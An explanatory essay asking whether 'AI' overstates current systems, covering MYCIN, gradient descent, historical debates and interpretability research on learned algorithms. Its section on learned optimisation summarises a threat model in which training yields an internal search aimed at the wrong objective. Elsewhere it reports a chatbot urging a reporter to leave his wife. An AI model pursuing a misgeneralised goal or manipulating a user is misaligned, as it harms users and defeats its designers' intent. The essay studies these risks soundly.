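# Machine learning, optimisation and general intelligence: does the term AI obscure what current systems can do?

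## The claim that today's AI is only machine learning applied to optimisation

Artificial intelligence (AI) is a research field that the computer scientist John McCarthy and three colleagues named in a 1955 funding proposal. In ordinary speech, AI also means the products of that field, such as chatbots, translation programs, face matching and programs that play board games. Most of these products now depend on machine learning, in which engineers adjust a program to data or feedback instead of writing its rules by hand. This adjustment is a form of optimisation, the search for values that make a stated quantity as large or as small as possible.

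Many people, including some specialists, think the term AI is too grand for current systems. They argue that what companies sell as AI is only machine learning applied to optimisation, that each system does one narrow job, and that no system can do more than its designers programmed. *Artificial Intelligence*, a chapter of an open textbook from Clemson University, quotes the AI researcher Roger Schank as saying that most of what we call AI consists of systems that "are merely sophisticated machine learning programs". Mind Matters (2021) quotes Michael Jordan, a pioneer of machine learning, who complained that people talk as if there were "some kind of intelligent thought in computers" competing with humans, when there is no such thing.

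### Three claims inside the one

Part of the claim is that a system can do only what its designers specify. James Lewis states this most bluntly, in a commentary for the Center for European Policy Analysis (CEPA). He argues that machines have instructions but no intent, and that an AI system's mistakes come either from coding errors or from a lack of rules for how people should write the code. He grants that a program sometimes works out a course of action and then writes the code to implement it, but he still sees this as a machine carrying out human instructions.

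Edesess (2026), in *Profound confusion vexes AI 'doomers'*, makes a similar argument about Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which told the New York Times reporter Kevin Roose that it was in love with him and urged him to leave his wife. Microsoft could not tell Roose why. Edesess sees no mystery, because the chatbot was designed to produce the words most likely to follow a prompt, given its training text, and that text includes many romance novels.

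Lewis and Edesess don't quite agree, though. Lewis traces behaviour to instructions that somebody wrote, well or badly. Edesess traces it to a general aim (continue the text plausibly) and a large amount of text, and on his account nobody at Microsoft told the system to declare love to reporters. The Los Angeles Times op-ed *The real danger of AI is treating it like a human* (2026) is closer to Edesess, arguing that AI "doesn't discover behaviors on its own" and that its outputs reflect design choices, training data and the incentives of the people who build it. So "only what its designers programmed" can mean that designers chose the behaviour, or merely that they chose the ingredients that produced it. The weaker reading is much easier to defend but rules out much less, since people can choose ingredients without knowing what they will produce.

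The claim is also that today's systems are narrow, meaning that each performs well on one task or a small family of tasks and not outside it. General intelligence is competence across many kinds of task, including unfamiliar ones, though definitions differ. The linguist Emily Bender's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) is the strongest current statement of the view that today's systems are narrow. It lists what is called AI: programs that predict the shape of proteins, pick moves in chess or Go, translate, transcribe speech, recommend products, match photographs of faces and generate text. Bender argues that these are all separate systems and that, even where some share components, "they are all purpose-built". The London policy institute Chatham House (2023) had already written in April of that year, a long time ago in this field, that the technology could only imitate narrow facets of human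 intelligence in certain narrow tasks, and that victories at chess or Go do not show that it will succeed in the physical world. Hackaday's *But Just What Is This 'Artificial Intelligence'?* (2026) gives a popular version of the argument, that each so-called AI system copies one fragment of human cognition. Machine vision, for example, reproduces part of seeing without the reasoning that goes with it in animals.

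The remaining claim is that the name "AI" keeps people from noticing where the behaviour comes from and how narrow it is. According to Bender, if one word covers protein folding, chess and conversation, listeners picture a single thing that does all of them. Such a thing would have to be a flexible learner. Chatham House worried about the effect on governments and cited a national strategy that proposed requiring AI-based solutions in other publicly financed investments. It also reported that, as a remedy, the Center on Privacy and Technology at Georgetown Law had stopped using the terms "AI" and "machine learning" altogether. Its staff now describe the particular technology instead, such as software whose sellers advertise that it can label workers' emotions from photographs and video. Technology and Society's *On the Speculative Terminology Surrounding AI* (2026) suggests that the trouble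 may have begun with the naming of the field.

Science 2.0's *Defining AI* (2026) finds the term AI vague, pointing out that one respectable-looking definition, machines that perceive their surroundings and act to fulfil a purpose, also covers thermostats. But it dismisses the objection that language models are "just large neural networks", because human intelligence may not be doing anything different.

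These claims about origins, breadth and the name are independent of one another. A program could do only what its programmers specified and still cover many subjects, and a product's name can mislead buyers whatever the product can do.

### MYCIN, a program that specialists wrote by hand

"It only does what they programmed" describes expert systems very well. These are AI programs that apply rules drawn from human specialists to one field. MYCIN, which Stanford researchers built in the 1970s, is among the best known. It advised physicians on antibiotics for bacterial infections of the blood and, later, for meningitis. Shortliffe describes how the program works in *Details of the Consultation System*. MYCIN had 200 rules in 1975 and almost 500 by 1978.

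One rule is roughly that if the organism is gram-negative (a result of a standard laboratory stain), rod-shaped and aerobic, then there is strongly suggestive evidence (.8) that it belongs to the Enterobacteriaceae, a large family of bacteria. The .8 is a certainty factor, a number between −1 and +1 that a specialist attached to the rule. A factor of +1 means the conclusion is definitely true, −1 means it is definitely false, and 0 means there is no evidence or the evidence balances out. Shortliffe presents these numbers as an alternative to probabilities.

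The facts about a patient carry certainty factors too. Suppose the program has stored 1.0 for gram-negative, .8 for rod-shaped and .6 for aerobic. It takes the lowest of the three, .6, as its confidence in the whole "if" part and multiplies it by the rule's own certainty factor, .8. It then enters the result, .48, in the patient's record beside the name of the family. If any condition had been at .2 or less, the program would have treated it as false and not applied the rule. The developers chose this threshold by trial.

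A consultation chains such rules together, working backwards from a goal. The goal rule, RULE092, is in effect an instruction to compile a list of possible drugs and choose the best if some organism requires therapy. To test that condition, the program looks for rules about when an organism requires therapy and finds RULE090, under which organisms associated with significant disease do. Several more rules determine significance. Under RULE038, for example, an organism from a normally sterile site is probably significant. No rule infers the site of a culture, so the program prints a question for the physician and uses the answer to resolve the earlier rules in the chain.

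The developers deliberately left the rules unlinked, so nobody wrote out the path for a particular patient. The program chained the rules together during each consultation, based on the answers it received. But a person had written every rule in the chain as a readable sentence, and on request the program printed the rule behind its current question.

MYCIN's advice was good. Yu, Fagan and colleagues report a blinded test from 1979 in *An Evaluation of MYCIN's Advice*. A physician unfamiliar with the program's methods picked ten difficult meningitis cases from hospital records. Each case had ten prescriptions: MYCIN's, those of five Stanford faculty specialists, a research fellow, a resident and a medical student, and the treatment the patient had actually received. Eight outside specialists graded them all without knowing who had prescribed what, or that one prescriber was a computer program.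 They rated 65% of MYCIN's prescriptions acceptable. The faculty specialists' scores ranged from 42.5% to 62.5% and averaged 55.5%, and the student scored 30%.

A majority of the graders accepted MYCIN's choice in seven of the ten cases. In the other three, MYCIN prescribed penicillin, but many graders wanted a combination of two drugs. MYCIN never failed to cover a treatable pathogen, while the student missed a treatable pathogen in three cases. Ten cases is a very small sample, as Yu and colleagues acknowledge, and MYCIN and the best faculty member differed by only two ratings out of 80. The strongest claim the data support is probably that MYCIN was as good as the specialists.

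MYCIN failed outside its field, often without indicating that a case was outside it. McCarthy (1984) called such programs "brittle" in *Some Expert Systems Need Common Sense*. When told that a patient had cholera bacteria in the intestines, MYCIN recommended two weeks of tetracycline and nothing else. McCarthy noted that the drug would presumably kill the bacteria, but the patient would most likely be dead long before then. A physician would know to treat the diarrhoea. MYCIN printed "unrecognized response" for bacteria missing from its lists, such as the one that causes Legionnaires' disease, which doctors came to understand only after the program was finished.

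McCarthy traced MYCIN's limitations to its variables, which represented bacteria, symptoms, tests, sites of infection and drugs, but not illness, doctors or death. The program couldn't even compare patients with one another, so it would have been difficult to modify it to learn from its cases. When he wrote, nobody had put MYCIN into production use, partly because someone would have had to keep adding new tests, drugs and diagnoses by hand.

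### Machine learning as optimisation

Science 2.0 quotes the computer scientist Tom Mitchell's working definition, under which a program learns if its performance at some class of tasks, on some measure, improves with experience. By that standard MYCIN did not learn, but a program consisting of a few lines of arithmetic can.

The model y = wx has one parameter, w, which is a number that training adjusts. The data consist of a single example, in which x is 2 and y should be 6. The objective, which is the quantity training should reduce, is the squared error, (6 − 2w)². If w starts at 0, the prediction is 0 and the squared error is 36.

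The program uses the slope of the error with respect to w to decide which way to move w. Calculus gives this slope as −4(6 − 2w), which is −24 at the start. A negative slope means that raising w lowers the error. The program therefore moves w in the opposite direction to the slope, by the size of the slope times a small step size. Here the step size is 0.05, so the program adds 1.2 to w. It then calculates the slope at the new value and moves w again.

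| Steps taken | w | Prediction at x = 2 | Squared error | Slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 36 | −24 |
| 1 | 1.2 | 2.4 | 12.96 | −14.4 |
| 2 | 1.92 | 3.84 | 4.67 | −8.64 |
| 3 | 2.35 | 4.70 | 1.68 | −5.18 |

Each step leaves 60% of the remaining distance to 3, so after ten steps w is about 2.98, and it keeps getting closer. This procedure is called gradient descent. The step size matters, because at 0.25 the same program would alternate between 0 and 6 forever.

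People specified the form of the equation, the example, the error measure, the step size and the starting point. Together, these choices determine that w ends up at 3, although nobody entered that value. Someone who believes that programs do only what their designers specify can cite these choices as evidence. A sceptic can reply that they don't include the rule the program ends up using, "multiply by 3".

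The example also shows that a model can fit its training data perfectly and still fail to generalise, that is, to perform well on cases that were not in that data. At x = 5 the fitted model predicts 15. This is correct if the true relation is y = 3x, but if it is y = x + 4, which passes through the same training point, the correct answer is 9.

Training a neural network is the same procedure with far more parameters. The network consists of layers of simple units, and each layer's outputs are the next layer's inputs. Each unit multiplies its inputs by parameters, adds the results and applies a simple nonlinear function, such as a threshold, to the sum. Training calculates the slope of the error for every parameter at once and adjusts each one slightly. Networks that classify images can have tens to hundreds of millions of parameters, and large language models have from tens of billions to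 over a trillion. Anybody can see the rule when the only parameter is 3, but a person can learn very little from reading a billion parameters.

A large language model is a neural network trained to predict text. Given a passage, it assigns a probability to every possible next word (strictly, to fragments of words). The higher the probability it gave the word that actually came next, the smaller its error. A common measure of the error is the negative natural logarithm of that probability, which is 2.30 for a probability of one in ten and 0.69 for one in two. Gradient descent lowers the average error over a very large body of text. Developers usually follow this with further training on feedback, such as people's judgements of which of two answers is better.

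Some of that later training is reinforcement learning, which does not need a correct answer to copy. The program tries an action, a scoring rule or a human judge gives it a numerical score (the reward), and training adjusts the parameters to make actions that led to higher rewards more likely. In a board game, the reward can simply be 1 for a win and 0 for a loss. The designers write the reward and the rules of the game, and the program learns which moves to make through training.

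### Training a model and solving a problem with it

"Machine learning applied to optimisation" conflates two different searches, which the small model can illustrate. During training, x and y stay fixed at 2 and 6 while w varies. Now suppose that training is over, w is 3, and the model predicts revenue y from the quantity x that a factory makes, at a cost of x². The owner wants to maximise profit, 3x − x², which peaks at 2.25 when x is 1.5. Finding that x is also optimisation, but w stays fixed while x varies, and the result is a decision about the factory rather than a change to the model.

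Either search can occur without the other. A delivery firm can compute its cheapest routes with an exact mathematical method that involves no learning. Training a chatbot involves a vast optimisation, but a user who asks it to explain the French Revolution is not asking it to maximise or minimise anything. Warren Powell's *The 7 levels of AI*, from Princeton University, places technologies that have to be trained, including language models, at level 4 and deterministic optimisation at level 5.

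"It is all optimisation" is true of how nearly every current model was trained, but we can infer little from that about what people use the models for. If a critic means that AI systems are good only for optimisation problems, such as routes, schedules or game moves, that is a claim about the range of tasks AI can do, and the mathematics of training cannot settle it.

### Hand-written or learned, narrow or broad

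"Narrow" and "programmed" are separate properties, though people often mention them together. MYCIN was both, but there are examples of every combination.

| | Narrow | Broad |
|---|---|---|
| **Hand-written** | MYCIN | General Problem Solver and Cyc (broad in aim) |
| **Learned** | A Go program trained by playing against itself | A large language model |

The General Problem Solver, which Allen Newell and Herbert Simon developed with colleagues from the late 1950s, was an attempt to formalise problem-solving in general. It separated the general machinery of goals and subgoals from the details of any one subject. It never became general in practice, because it needed problems to be stated as one expression to turn into another by fixed rules, and most problems do not come in that form. Douglas Lenat began Cyc in 1984 and sought breadth differently, by having staff enter common-sense facts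 and rules by hand over many years. Both projects belong in the broad column because they were meant to be broad, whatever one thinks of the results.

The Go program is the reverse case, since its skill comes from training but it can only play Go. Bender separates several senses of "generalisation". Such a program may generalise in the ordinary sense, by playing well from positions it never met in training. Its learning algorithm may also be general, in that engineers could run it afresh on another game, though each trained program would still be a specialist. She finds the ambition to build a single system that learns as flexibly as people do far more problematic.

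She would presumably object to the last cell of the table, since she counts language models among the purpose-built systems, as machines for producing synthetic text. The cell means only that people can give the same set of parameters a translation, a tax question and a programming task, in words, without retraining in between, which was never possible with MYCIN or a Go program. It does not indicate how well the model does those tasks or how far that competence extends to unfamiliar ones.

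## Theory: what designers specify when a system learns

The belief that a machine can do only what people tell it to do is about a century older than the electronic computer. Its best-known statement is in *Notes by the Translator* (1843), which the English mathematician Ada Lovelace added to her translation of a paper on the Analytical Engine, a mechanical computer that Charles Babbage designed but never completed. In Note G she wrote that the engine has "no pretensions whatever to originate anything" and can do "whatever we know how to order it to perform". The same note sets out, operation by operation, how the engine would calculate the Bernoulli numbers, so she had in mind a machine for which a person writes down every step.

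In *No Ghost in the Machine*, Mark Halpern opens his case against thinking computers with this passage from Lovelace. Halpern, who joined IBM's programming research division in 1957, takes her to mean that a computer can do everything we know how to order it to do, and nothing else. On his reading, computers keep doing new things because people keep working out new orders to give them.

### Turing's reply: surprise and the child machine

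Alan Turing (1950), in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, pointed out that Lovelace had described the Analytical Engine without claiming that no machine could ever do more. Halpern calls this shabby, because elsewhere in the paper Turing paraphrases her as saying that a machine can only do what we tell it. Halpern may well be right about what Lovelace meant, but this matters little because Turing also answered the stronger version of her claim.

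Machines often surprised Turing, usually because he had not worked out what they would do, or had worked it out carelessly. He thought that people who believe machines cannot surprise us assume that anyone who knows a fact immediately knows everything that follows from it. But someone can write the rules of chess on a single page, for example, without knowing the best reply to every opening.

Halpern objects that surprise is a feeling in the observer. If a magician announces that an elephant will vanish, the audience is surprised when it does and even more surprised when it doesn't. This is a good objection to inferring from surprise that a machine thinks. But Turing's point about consequences still holds, because a person can write all of a system's rules without being able to predict what it will do.

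Turing's other answer was a machine that learns. He estimated that about sixty programmers would need fifty years to write an adult mind by hand. He wanted a faster method, so he proposed writing a much simpler program, a "child machine", and teaching it, partly through rewards and punishments. He expected that the teacher would often know little about what was going on inside the machine but could still predict its behaviour to some extent. He thought such a machine made Lovelace's sentence look strange.

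Turing also asked how learning can change a machine's rules if those rules determine everything it does. He answered that learning changes only the less basic rules, while the rules that govern learning stay the same, and he compared this arrangement to the United States Constitution. In today's terms, the training procedure stays fixed while the parameters change. Turing had taught one child machine a few things, but he considered his methods too unorthodox for the experiment to count as a success.

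### Wiener, Samuel and a program that learned draughts

Ten years later, there was a working example. *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (Wiener, 1960) rejected the popular belief that a machine can produce only what people have put into it. Norbert Wiener, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, had founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines. His evidence was a kind of program that played draughts (checkers) and could beat the person who wrote it after 10 to 20 hours of play and instruction.

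Wiener granted that such a program could consider only a fixed repertoire of factors. He found originality in its tactics and in the weight it gave to each factor. He also granted that people might eventually understand any machine they could build, but he thought that the understanding could come long after the machine had finished its task, when it would be too late to intervene. (He worried separately that a machine might satisfy a badly stated objective in a way nobody wanted.)

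Arthur Samuel of IBM, who had written a famous draughts program of this kind, replied in *Science* that September. In a passage reproduced in Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes*, he denies that a machine has a will and insists that, apart from the occasional malfunction, "nothing comes out which has not been put in". He argued that any intentions the machine seems to have are the programmer's, or follow from them by rules the programmer specified, and that to believe otherwise is to believe in magic or to think that human will is an illusion. He was still critical of Wiener in draft comments from March 1981, which describe Wiener's "almost paranoid obsession" with the dangers of automation (Samuel, 1981).

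The two men agreed about what the program could do. Samuel's 1959 paper, *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers*, reported that a computer could learn to play better than its programmer after 8 or 10 hours of machine play. They disagreed about what counts as putting something into the program, and the details of the program matter to that question.

Samuel's draughts program looked several moves ahead, scored the positions it could reach and chose the move with the best score, assuming the opponent would always pick the reply that was worst for the program. The score was a weighted sum of terms measuring features of the board, such as how freely the pieces could move. Samuel programmed the rules and the look-ahead procedure, and listed 38 terms that might be relevant. The program used 16 of these at a time and set their signs and weights itself. Samuel did not let it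 adjust one more term, the advantage in pieces, because that term defined the program's goal. If the sign of that term had been reversed, the program would have played to lose its pieces and become better at doing so with practice.

To learn, the program split into two players, Alpha and Beta. After each move, Alpha compared the score it had given an earlier position with the score it got by looking ahead from the current position. If the later score was higher, the earlier one had probably been too low, so Alpha shifted weight towards the terms that had raised it. Alpha also replaced terms that seemed useless with others from the reserve list. Beta's weights stayed fixed during a game, and if Alpha won, Beta received Alpha's weights. If Alpha failed about three times, the program set the weight of Alpha's leading term to zero to get it unstuck.

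In the first 28 games, at least 20 different terms held the largest weight at some point, and two returned to the top with their signs reversed. By the end, the program was approaching what people described as better-than-average play. However, it often went wrong when an opponent played weakly, and it still could not win with two kings against one in a double corner. Samuel then made the learning procedure more stable, and the next series of games went better.

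Samuel's 1960 argument implies that he put in the weights indirectly, by writing the procedure that set them. This is consistent, but it makes "put in" cover everything that follows from what a programmer writes, whether or not the programmer knows it. In 1959, Samuel himself had described the correct signs and weights as "unknown and unspecified". The choice he offers between magic and an illusory human will is also unfair, because someone can deny that the program had any will and still notice that Samuel did not know the weights until the program had found them.

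Wiener also overreached when he concluded that such programs escape "the completely effective control of the man who has made them". Samuel could stop the program, restore earlier weights or rewrite the procedure whenever he liked, so losing to it at draughts did not mean losing control of it. Their dispute also concerns only where behaviour comes from. The program could outplay its author at draughts but could do nothing else, so it is not evidence of broad ability.

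### What people write and what training produces

Designers of modern learning systems specify much the same kinds of things as Samuel did. They choose an objective and an architecture, which is the form of the calculation with its parameters left open. They select the data, or build the setting that generates it, and write the training procedure. Training then sets the values of the parameters.

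| | Samuel's draughts program | A large language model |
|---|---|---|
| **Architecture** | Look-ahead and a weighted sum of 16 terms | Layers of simple units |
| **Objective** | Make each score agree with the score found later, with the piece advantage fixed | Give high probability to the text that comes next |
| **Data** | Games, mostly between Alpha and Beta | Text that developers collect and filter, then feedback |
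| **Training procedure** | Adjust weights and swap terms between moves | Gradient descent |
| **What training produces** | The choice of terms, their signs and their weights | Billions of parameters |

In symbols, if the model with parameters θ predicts f(x; θ) for an input x, and the data consist of n examples with correct answers y, then training looks for the θ that makes this average small:

L(θ) = (1/n) × [loss(f(x₁; θ), y₁) + … + loss(f(xₙ; θ), yₙ)]

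Here "loss" means the error on one example. The formula includes only the n examples in the data, so it places no direct requirement on what the model does with any other input.

The one-parameter model y = wx fitted its only training point and could still be wrong elsewhere. A model that fits two points can be wrong elsewhere too. The line y = x and the curve y = x² both pass through (0, 0) and (1, 1), so both have zero loss on those points, and no amount of further training on them can distinguish the two. Yet at x = 2 the line gives 2 and the curve gives 4.

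Gradient descent still settles on one solution. For example, the model y = ax + bx² includes both the line (a = 1, b = 0) and the curve (a = 0, b = 1). It always predicts 0 at x = 0 and a + b at x = 1, so the loss is zero whenever a + b = 1. The slope of the loss is the same for a as for b, so each step changes both by the same amount and the difference between them stays fixed. If both start at 0, training ends with a and b at one half, and the model predicts 3 at x = 2. If a starts at 0.5 and b at −0.5, training ends with the line, and if those starting values are swapped, it ends with the curve.

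In large networks, developers normally let a random-number generator supply the starting values. The generator is part of the program, so the program still determines the answer, but nobody picked those values in order to get 2 instead of 4.

A third data point at (2, 4) would rule out everything except the curve, though adding a cubic term to the model would again allow many solutions. Designers can also specify a preference among the solutions that fit. A common preference is for small parameters. Without the third point, this favours setting each parameter to one half, which gives a prediction of 3 regardless of the true value.

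Samuel noticed a similar gap in his own program and mentioned it in a footnote. Alpha's learning rule rewarded agreement between earlier and later scores. A score that counted the squares on the board would agree perfectly, because the number of squares never changes, but it would be useless for playing draughts. Samuel ruled out this particular failure by hand, by including a fixed term for piece advantage.

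### Equal test scores and different behaviour

In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020), Alexander D'Amour and a large team, mostly at Google, measured how much designers' choices leave undetermined in real networks. They call a training process underspecified when it can produce many models that do equally well on held-out test data (unseen examples of the same kind as the training data) but differ in other ways that matter to users.

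In their main image experiment, the team trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard network for labelling photographs. The copies shared the same architecture, objective, data and training procedure, and differed only in the random seed, the number that fixes the starting parameters and the order of the photographs during training. ResNet-50 has about 25 million parameters and the training set, ImageNet, has about 1.3 million photographs, so training could reach many different solutions.

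On the ordinary test photographs, the copies performed almost identically, with a mean accuracy of about 76% and a standard deviation (a measure of spread) of 0.1 percentage points. The team then distorted the photographs. On heavily pixelated ones, mean accuracy fell to about 20% and the standard deviation rose to 2.4 points. With the contrast reduced, mean accuracy was about 9% and the standard deviation 0.8 points. Accuracy on the ordinary photographs was of little use for predicting which copies would do better on pixelated ones.

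The fall from 76% to 20% and the spread between copies are two different failures. Every copy did badly on pixelated photographs, so the fall mostly results from choices that all of them shared, such as the training data. Only the spread comes from what those choices left open. A sceptic could reasonably say that the designers' choices settled most of the outcome here and the random seed moved it by a few points.

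A few points can matter, though, depending on the use. D'Amour and colleagues found the same pattern in networks that grade photographs of the retina for diabetic eye disease. Copies that performed alike on the types of camera in the training data differed more on a type missing from it. A clinic that bought one copy could not have learned from the standard test score whether it was one of the better ones. The team recommends specifying the additional requirements and testing for them, which designers can do only for conditions they think of beforehand.

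### Could training produce a search?

Evan Hubinger and colleagues argue in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2019) that training could in principle leave open what a system aims at, as well as what it predicts. They consider mesa-optimisers, their term for trained networks that themselves run a search.

"Risks from Learned Optimization" defines an optimiser fairly strictly, as a system that internally searches through possible outputs, plans or strategies for those that score well on an objective represented inside the system. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle, but it is not an optimiser because it does not search for ways of doing so.

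A network trained to find its way out of a few mazes could store a route for each. With millions of different mazes, this would take far too many parameters, and a general procedure might fit in fewer: consider some moves, predict where each leads, score the results and take the best. Training rewards the network for getting out of the maze, not for searching as such, but if parameters that carry out a search do this better than the alternatives within reach, gradient descent may arrive at them.

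Such a network would need an internal score for comparing moves. If every exit in the training mazes happened to be green, a score for "reach the exit" and a score for "reach something green" would produce identical behaviour in training. In a maze with a green wall and a red exit, the two scores would lead to different moves, and a network that had learned the wrong one could search competently for a route to the wall.

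Samuel wrote his program's search himself, and training adjusted only the scoring. In Hubinger's case, training would produce the search that runs during use, without anyone writing it. This would make optimisation during use harder to distinguish from optimisation during training.

Hubinger and colleagues expect learned search to be more likely when tasks are varied and training favours compact solutions. They expect it to be less likely when designers supply a search from outside or penalise long calculations, which favours quick rules of thumb. Their paper shows by argument, without an experiment, that ordinary training could produce a search nobody wrote. Finding out whether any actual network contains one requires looking inside it.

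### Four senses of "specified"

The sceptic is right that training is an algorithm from start to finish and that nothing in it requires a will or magic. Anyone who runs the same code on the same data with the same random seed should get the same parameters, apart from small differences that parallel hardware can introduce. The data and objective also severely constrain the result. A draughts program, for example, can't translate French. But it doesn't follow that the designers knew, chose or could predict the result.

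Much of the disagreement comes from using "specified" to mean four different things. Designers cause a behaviour if it follows from what they wrote and set running. They intend it if they wanted the system to behave that way, and they foresee it if they could have predicted it. They understand it if they can explain how the rules or parameters produce it. These four senses apply differently to the hand-written medical program MYCIN than to the learning systems above.

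| Behaviour | Caused? | Intended? | Foreseen? | Understood? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MYCIN infers a family of bacteria from three laboratory findings | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| MYCIN offers a cholera patient only an antibiotic | Yes | No | Apparently not | Yes, from its rules |
| Samuel's program beats its programmer | Yes | Yes | In general, but not move by move | Partly |
| One copy of ResNet-50 handles pixelation better than another | Yes | No | No | Hardly |

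The cholera case shows that hand-written programs can also do things nobody intended or foresaw. They differ from learned systems in the last column. McCarthy could trace MYCIN's bad advice to what its variables left out. Samuel's 16 weights can also be read, though reading them doesn't explain why those weights win games. A system with 25 million parameters has too many to read.

Halpern, a firm sceptic, concedes most of these distinctions. He writes that a robot that kills a man will do so because its program caused it to, "whether or not the programmer intended it". He allows that a designer who adds enough layers of processing may not be able to foresee what the system will do. He also says that nobody knows which feature an image program uses to recognise a cat, and that it could be a single corner pixel that happened to be lit in every training picture of a cat. He concludes that responsibility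 always lies with people, never with the machine. The four senses are consistent with this, since a company can be responsible for a result it did not foresee, particularly if it released the system without testing for it.

His own description of machine learning is harder to reconcile with his reading of Lovelace. He says that such programs produce useful information "without our telling them exactly how to do it". If so, people knew how to order a computer to train but not how to order it to recognise cats. Lovelace's sentence remains true if the order is "adjust these parameters until the error is small", but it then no longer limits computers to tasks whose steps someone can write down. Samuel had also met this limit when he tried and failed to define some of the concepts that draughts experts seemed to use.

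Anyone who finds a rule in a trained network has found something that its designers did not know when they built it. This is true even if, as Halpern expects, everyone will see these programs as just more software once investigators work out what they do in their internal layers.

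## Laboratory studies of what trained networks have learned

People who build a neural network cannot look up the rule it uses, because nobody wrote one down. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to find the rule by studying the trained network's internal workings. Their results are relevant to the claim that systems do only what their designers programmed. They are much less informative about how broad a system's abilities are, because most of the tasks studied are tiny.

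### Reading a network and changing it

A network's parameters stay fixed once training ends, but each input produces new intermediate numbers, called activations, as it passes through the layers. Software can record every activation, so the difficulty is working out what they represent.

Researchers often read activations with a probe, a small separate model trained to predict some fact from the activations. If the probe works on new inputs, the activations contain that information, but the network may not use it. For example, a network that receives people's full addresses has their postcodes in its early layers, even if postcodes don't affect its answers. An elaborate probe might also compute the fact itself, so researchers often prefer linear probes, which can only take weighted sums.

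Researchers can test what a network uses to produce an answer by changing its activations and observing the output. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) did this in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* with Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial language model made by their employer, Anthropic. Asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the model answers Austin. The team replaced activity that seemed to represent Texas with activity that seemed to represent California, taken from a prompt about Oakland. The model then answered Sacramento. The swap should have made no difference if the model had relied only on a memorised link between Dallas and Austin.

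An intervention like this shows that the altered activity affects the answer to this prompt, but not that the label "Texas" is right wherever the activity occurs, or that the network has no other route to the same answer (the team thinks a memorised shortcut also contributed here). Deleting activity and seeing performance drop is weaker evidence than a swap that changes the answer in a predicted way, because the network may depend on the deleted activity even if that activity does not compute the answer.

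### Adding numbers by rotating them

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) give one of the most complete accounts of a learned algorithm in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*. They trained a small network to add modulo 113, which is like adding hours on a 113-hour clock. The total starts again after passing 113, so 100 + 50 is 37.

The network was a one-layer transformer. Transformers, the design behind most language models, combine attention layers, which move information between positions in the input, with layers that process each position separately. This network received two numbers and an equals sign, and scored each of the 113 possible answers. The numbers were arbitrary labels, so nothing in the input indicated that 6 comes after 5. The team trained the network on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs and tested it on the rest.

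The network soon memorised the training pairs, answering all of them correctly but doing badly on unseen pairs. After about 10,000 passes through the training data, its accuracy on unseen pairs rose to nearly 100%. Researchers call this delayed generalisation grokking.

The network had learned to add numbers by combining rotations, as on a clock face. The hour 9 is a rotation of 270 degrees from the top, and the hour 5 is a rotation of 150. Together they make 420 degrees, a full turn plus 60, so the hand points to 2. This is the remainder when 9 + 5 is divided by 12, and the rotation produces it without a separate step.

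The network represented each number n as a point on a circle, using the sine and cosine of an angle wn. Here w is 2πk/113, and the whole number k sets how many times the circle goes round as n runs from 0 to 113. To combine two rotations, it in effect used identities from school trigonometry:

cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb)

sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa)cos(wb) + cos(wa)sin(wb)

Its last step compared the result with every candidate answer c:

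cos(w(a + b − c)) = cos(w(a + b))cos(wc) + sin(w(a + b))sin(wc)

This cosine reaches its maximum of 1 when c is the correct answer, but with a single value of k, some wrong answers also score very close to 1. The network used five values of k and added the five waves, which all reach 1 together only at the correct answer. The table shows the scores for an answer that is wrong by 8, assuming all five waves have equal weight.

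| k | Correct answer | Answer wrong by 8 |
|---|---|---|
| 14 | 1 | 0.998 |
| 35 | 1 | −0.990 |
| 41 | 1 | 0.819 |
| 42 | 1 | 0.986 |
| 52 | 1 | −0.418 |
| **Total** | **5** | **1.395** |

Nanda and colleagues first suspected that the network used this method because almost all the values inside it rose and fell in regular waves as the input numbers changed. They then tested this in several ways, and found that 433 of the 512 units in the processing layer closely followed a simple formula in the sines and cosines of a single wave. When they replaced the output of all 433 with the formula's output, the loss rose by only 3% and accuracy didn't change.

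The researchers also removed parts of the network's calculation. When they removed everything except the five waves from the final scores, the loss fell by 70%, so the rest was mostly noise. When they instead removed the ten directions in the processing layer's activity that carry the sines and cosines of the five waves, the loss rose to 5.27, which is worse than the 4.73 expected from guessing at random among 113 answers. A mistaken account of the network's method would be unlikely to pass both tests.

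The team could then watch the method develop during training. The network memorised for the first 1,400 passes. Over the next 8,000 it built up the waves, but its accuracy on unseen pairs barely changed. Accuracy improved suddenly only when the network shed the memorised answers. This happened because the designers had used weight decay, which keeps shrinking the parameters, and the wave method needs smaller parameters than memorisation does. Without weight decay or something similar, the network did not grok.

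The sceptic can fairly credit the designers with that preference for small parameters. But the preference did not supply the trigonometric identities, which the team found by dissecting the network after training. In terms of the four senses of "specified", the designers caused this method, did not intend or foresee it, and came to understand it later.

A network's design can affect the method it learns. *Towards Empirical Interpretation of Internal Circuits and Properties in Grokked Transformers* (2024) mentions that networks without attention can learn modular addition by algorithms that don't depend on these identities. But the waves appeared again in *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026), where the network worked with images of the numbers. Each algorithm is narrow, since it does only modular addition.

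### Two accounts of ordinary arithmetic

Large language models are harder to analyse than a one-layer network. Lindsey and colleagues built a substitute for part of Claude 3.5 Haiku, using 30 million artificial units that are easier to interpret than the originals. They traced how these units influenced one another, then tested the hypotheses these traces suggested by intervening in the real model. They estimate that the traces gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The cases they published are successes, so they show what can happen inside a model but not how often it happens.

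When the prompt is 36 + 59, the model follows two paths at once. One path approximates the sum by combining something near 36 with something near 60, which gives a result near 92. The other uses only the last digits and finds the final digit exactly, through something like a memorised table entry in which 6 and 9 give a number ending in 5. The number nearest 92 that ends in 5 is 95, the correct answer.

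This would be a sound way to add if the approximate path were never off by more than 4, because numbers with the same last digit are at least 10 apart. But nothing in training guarantees that accuracy.

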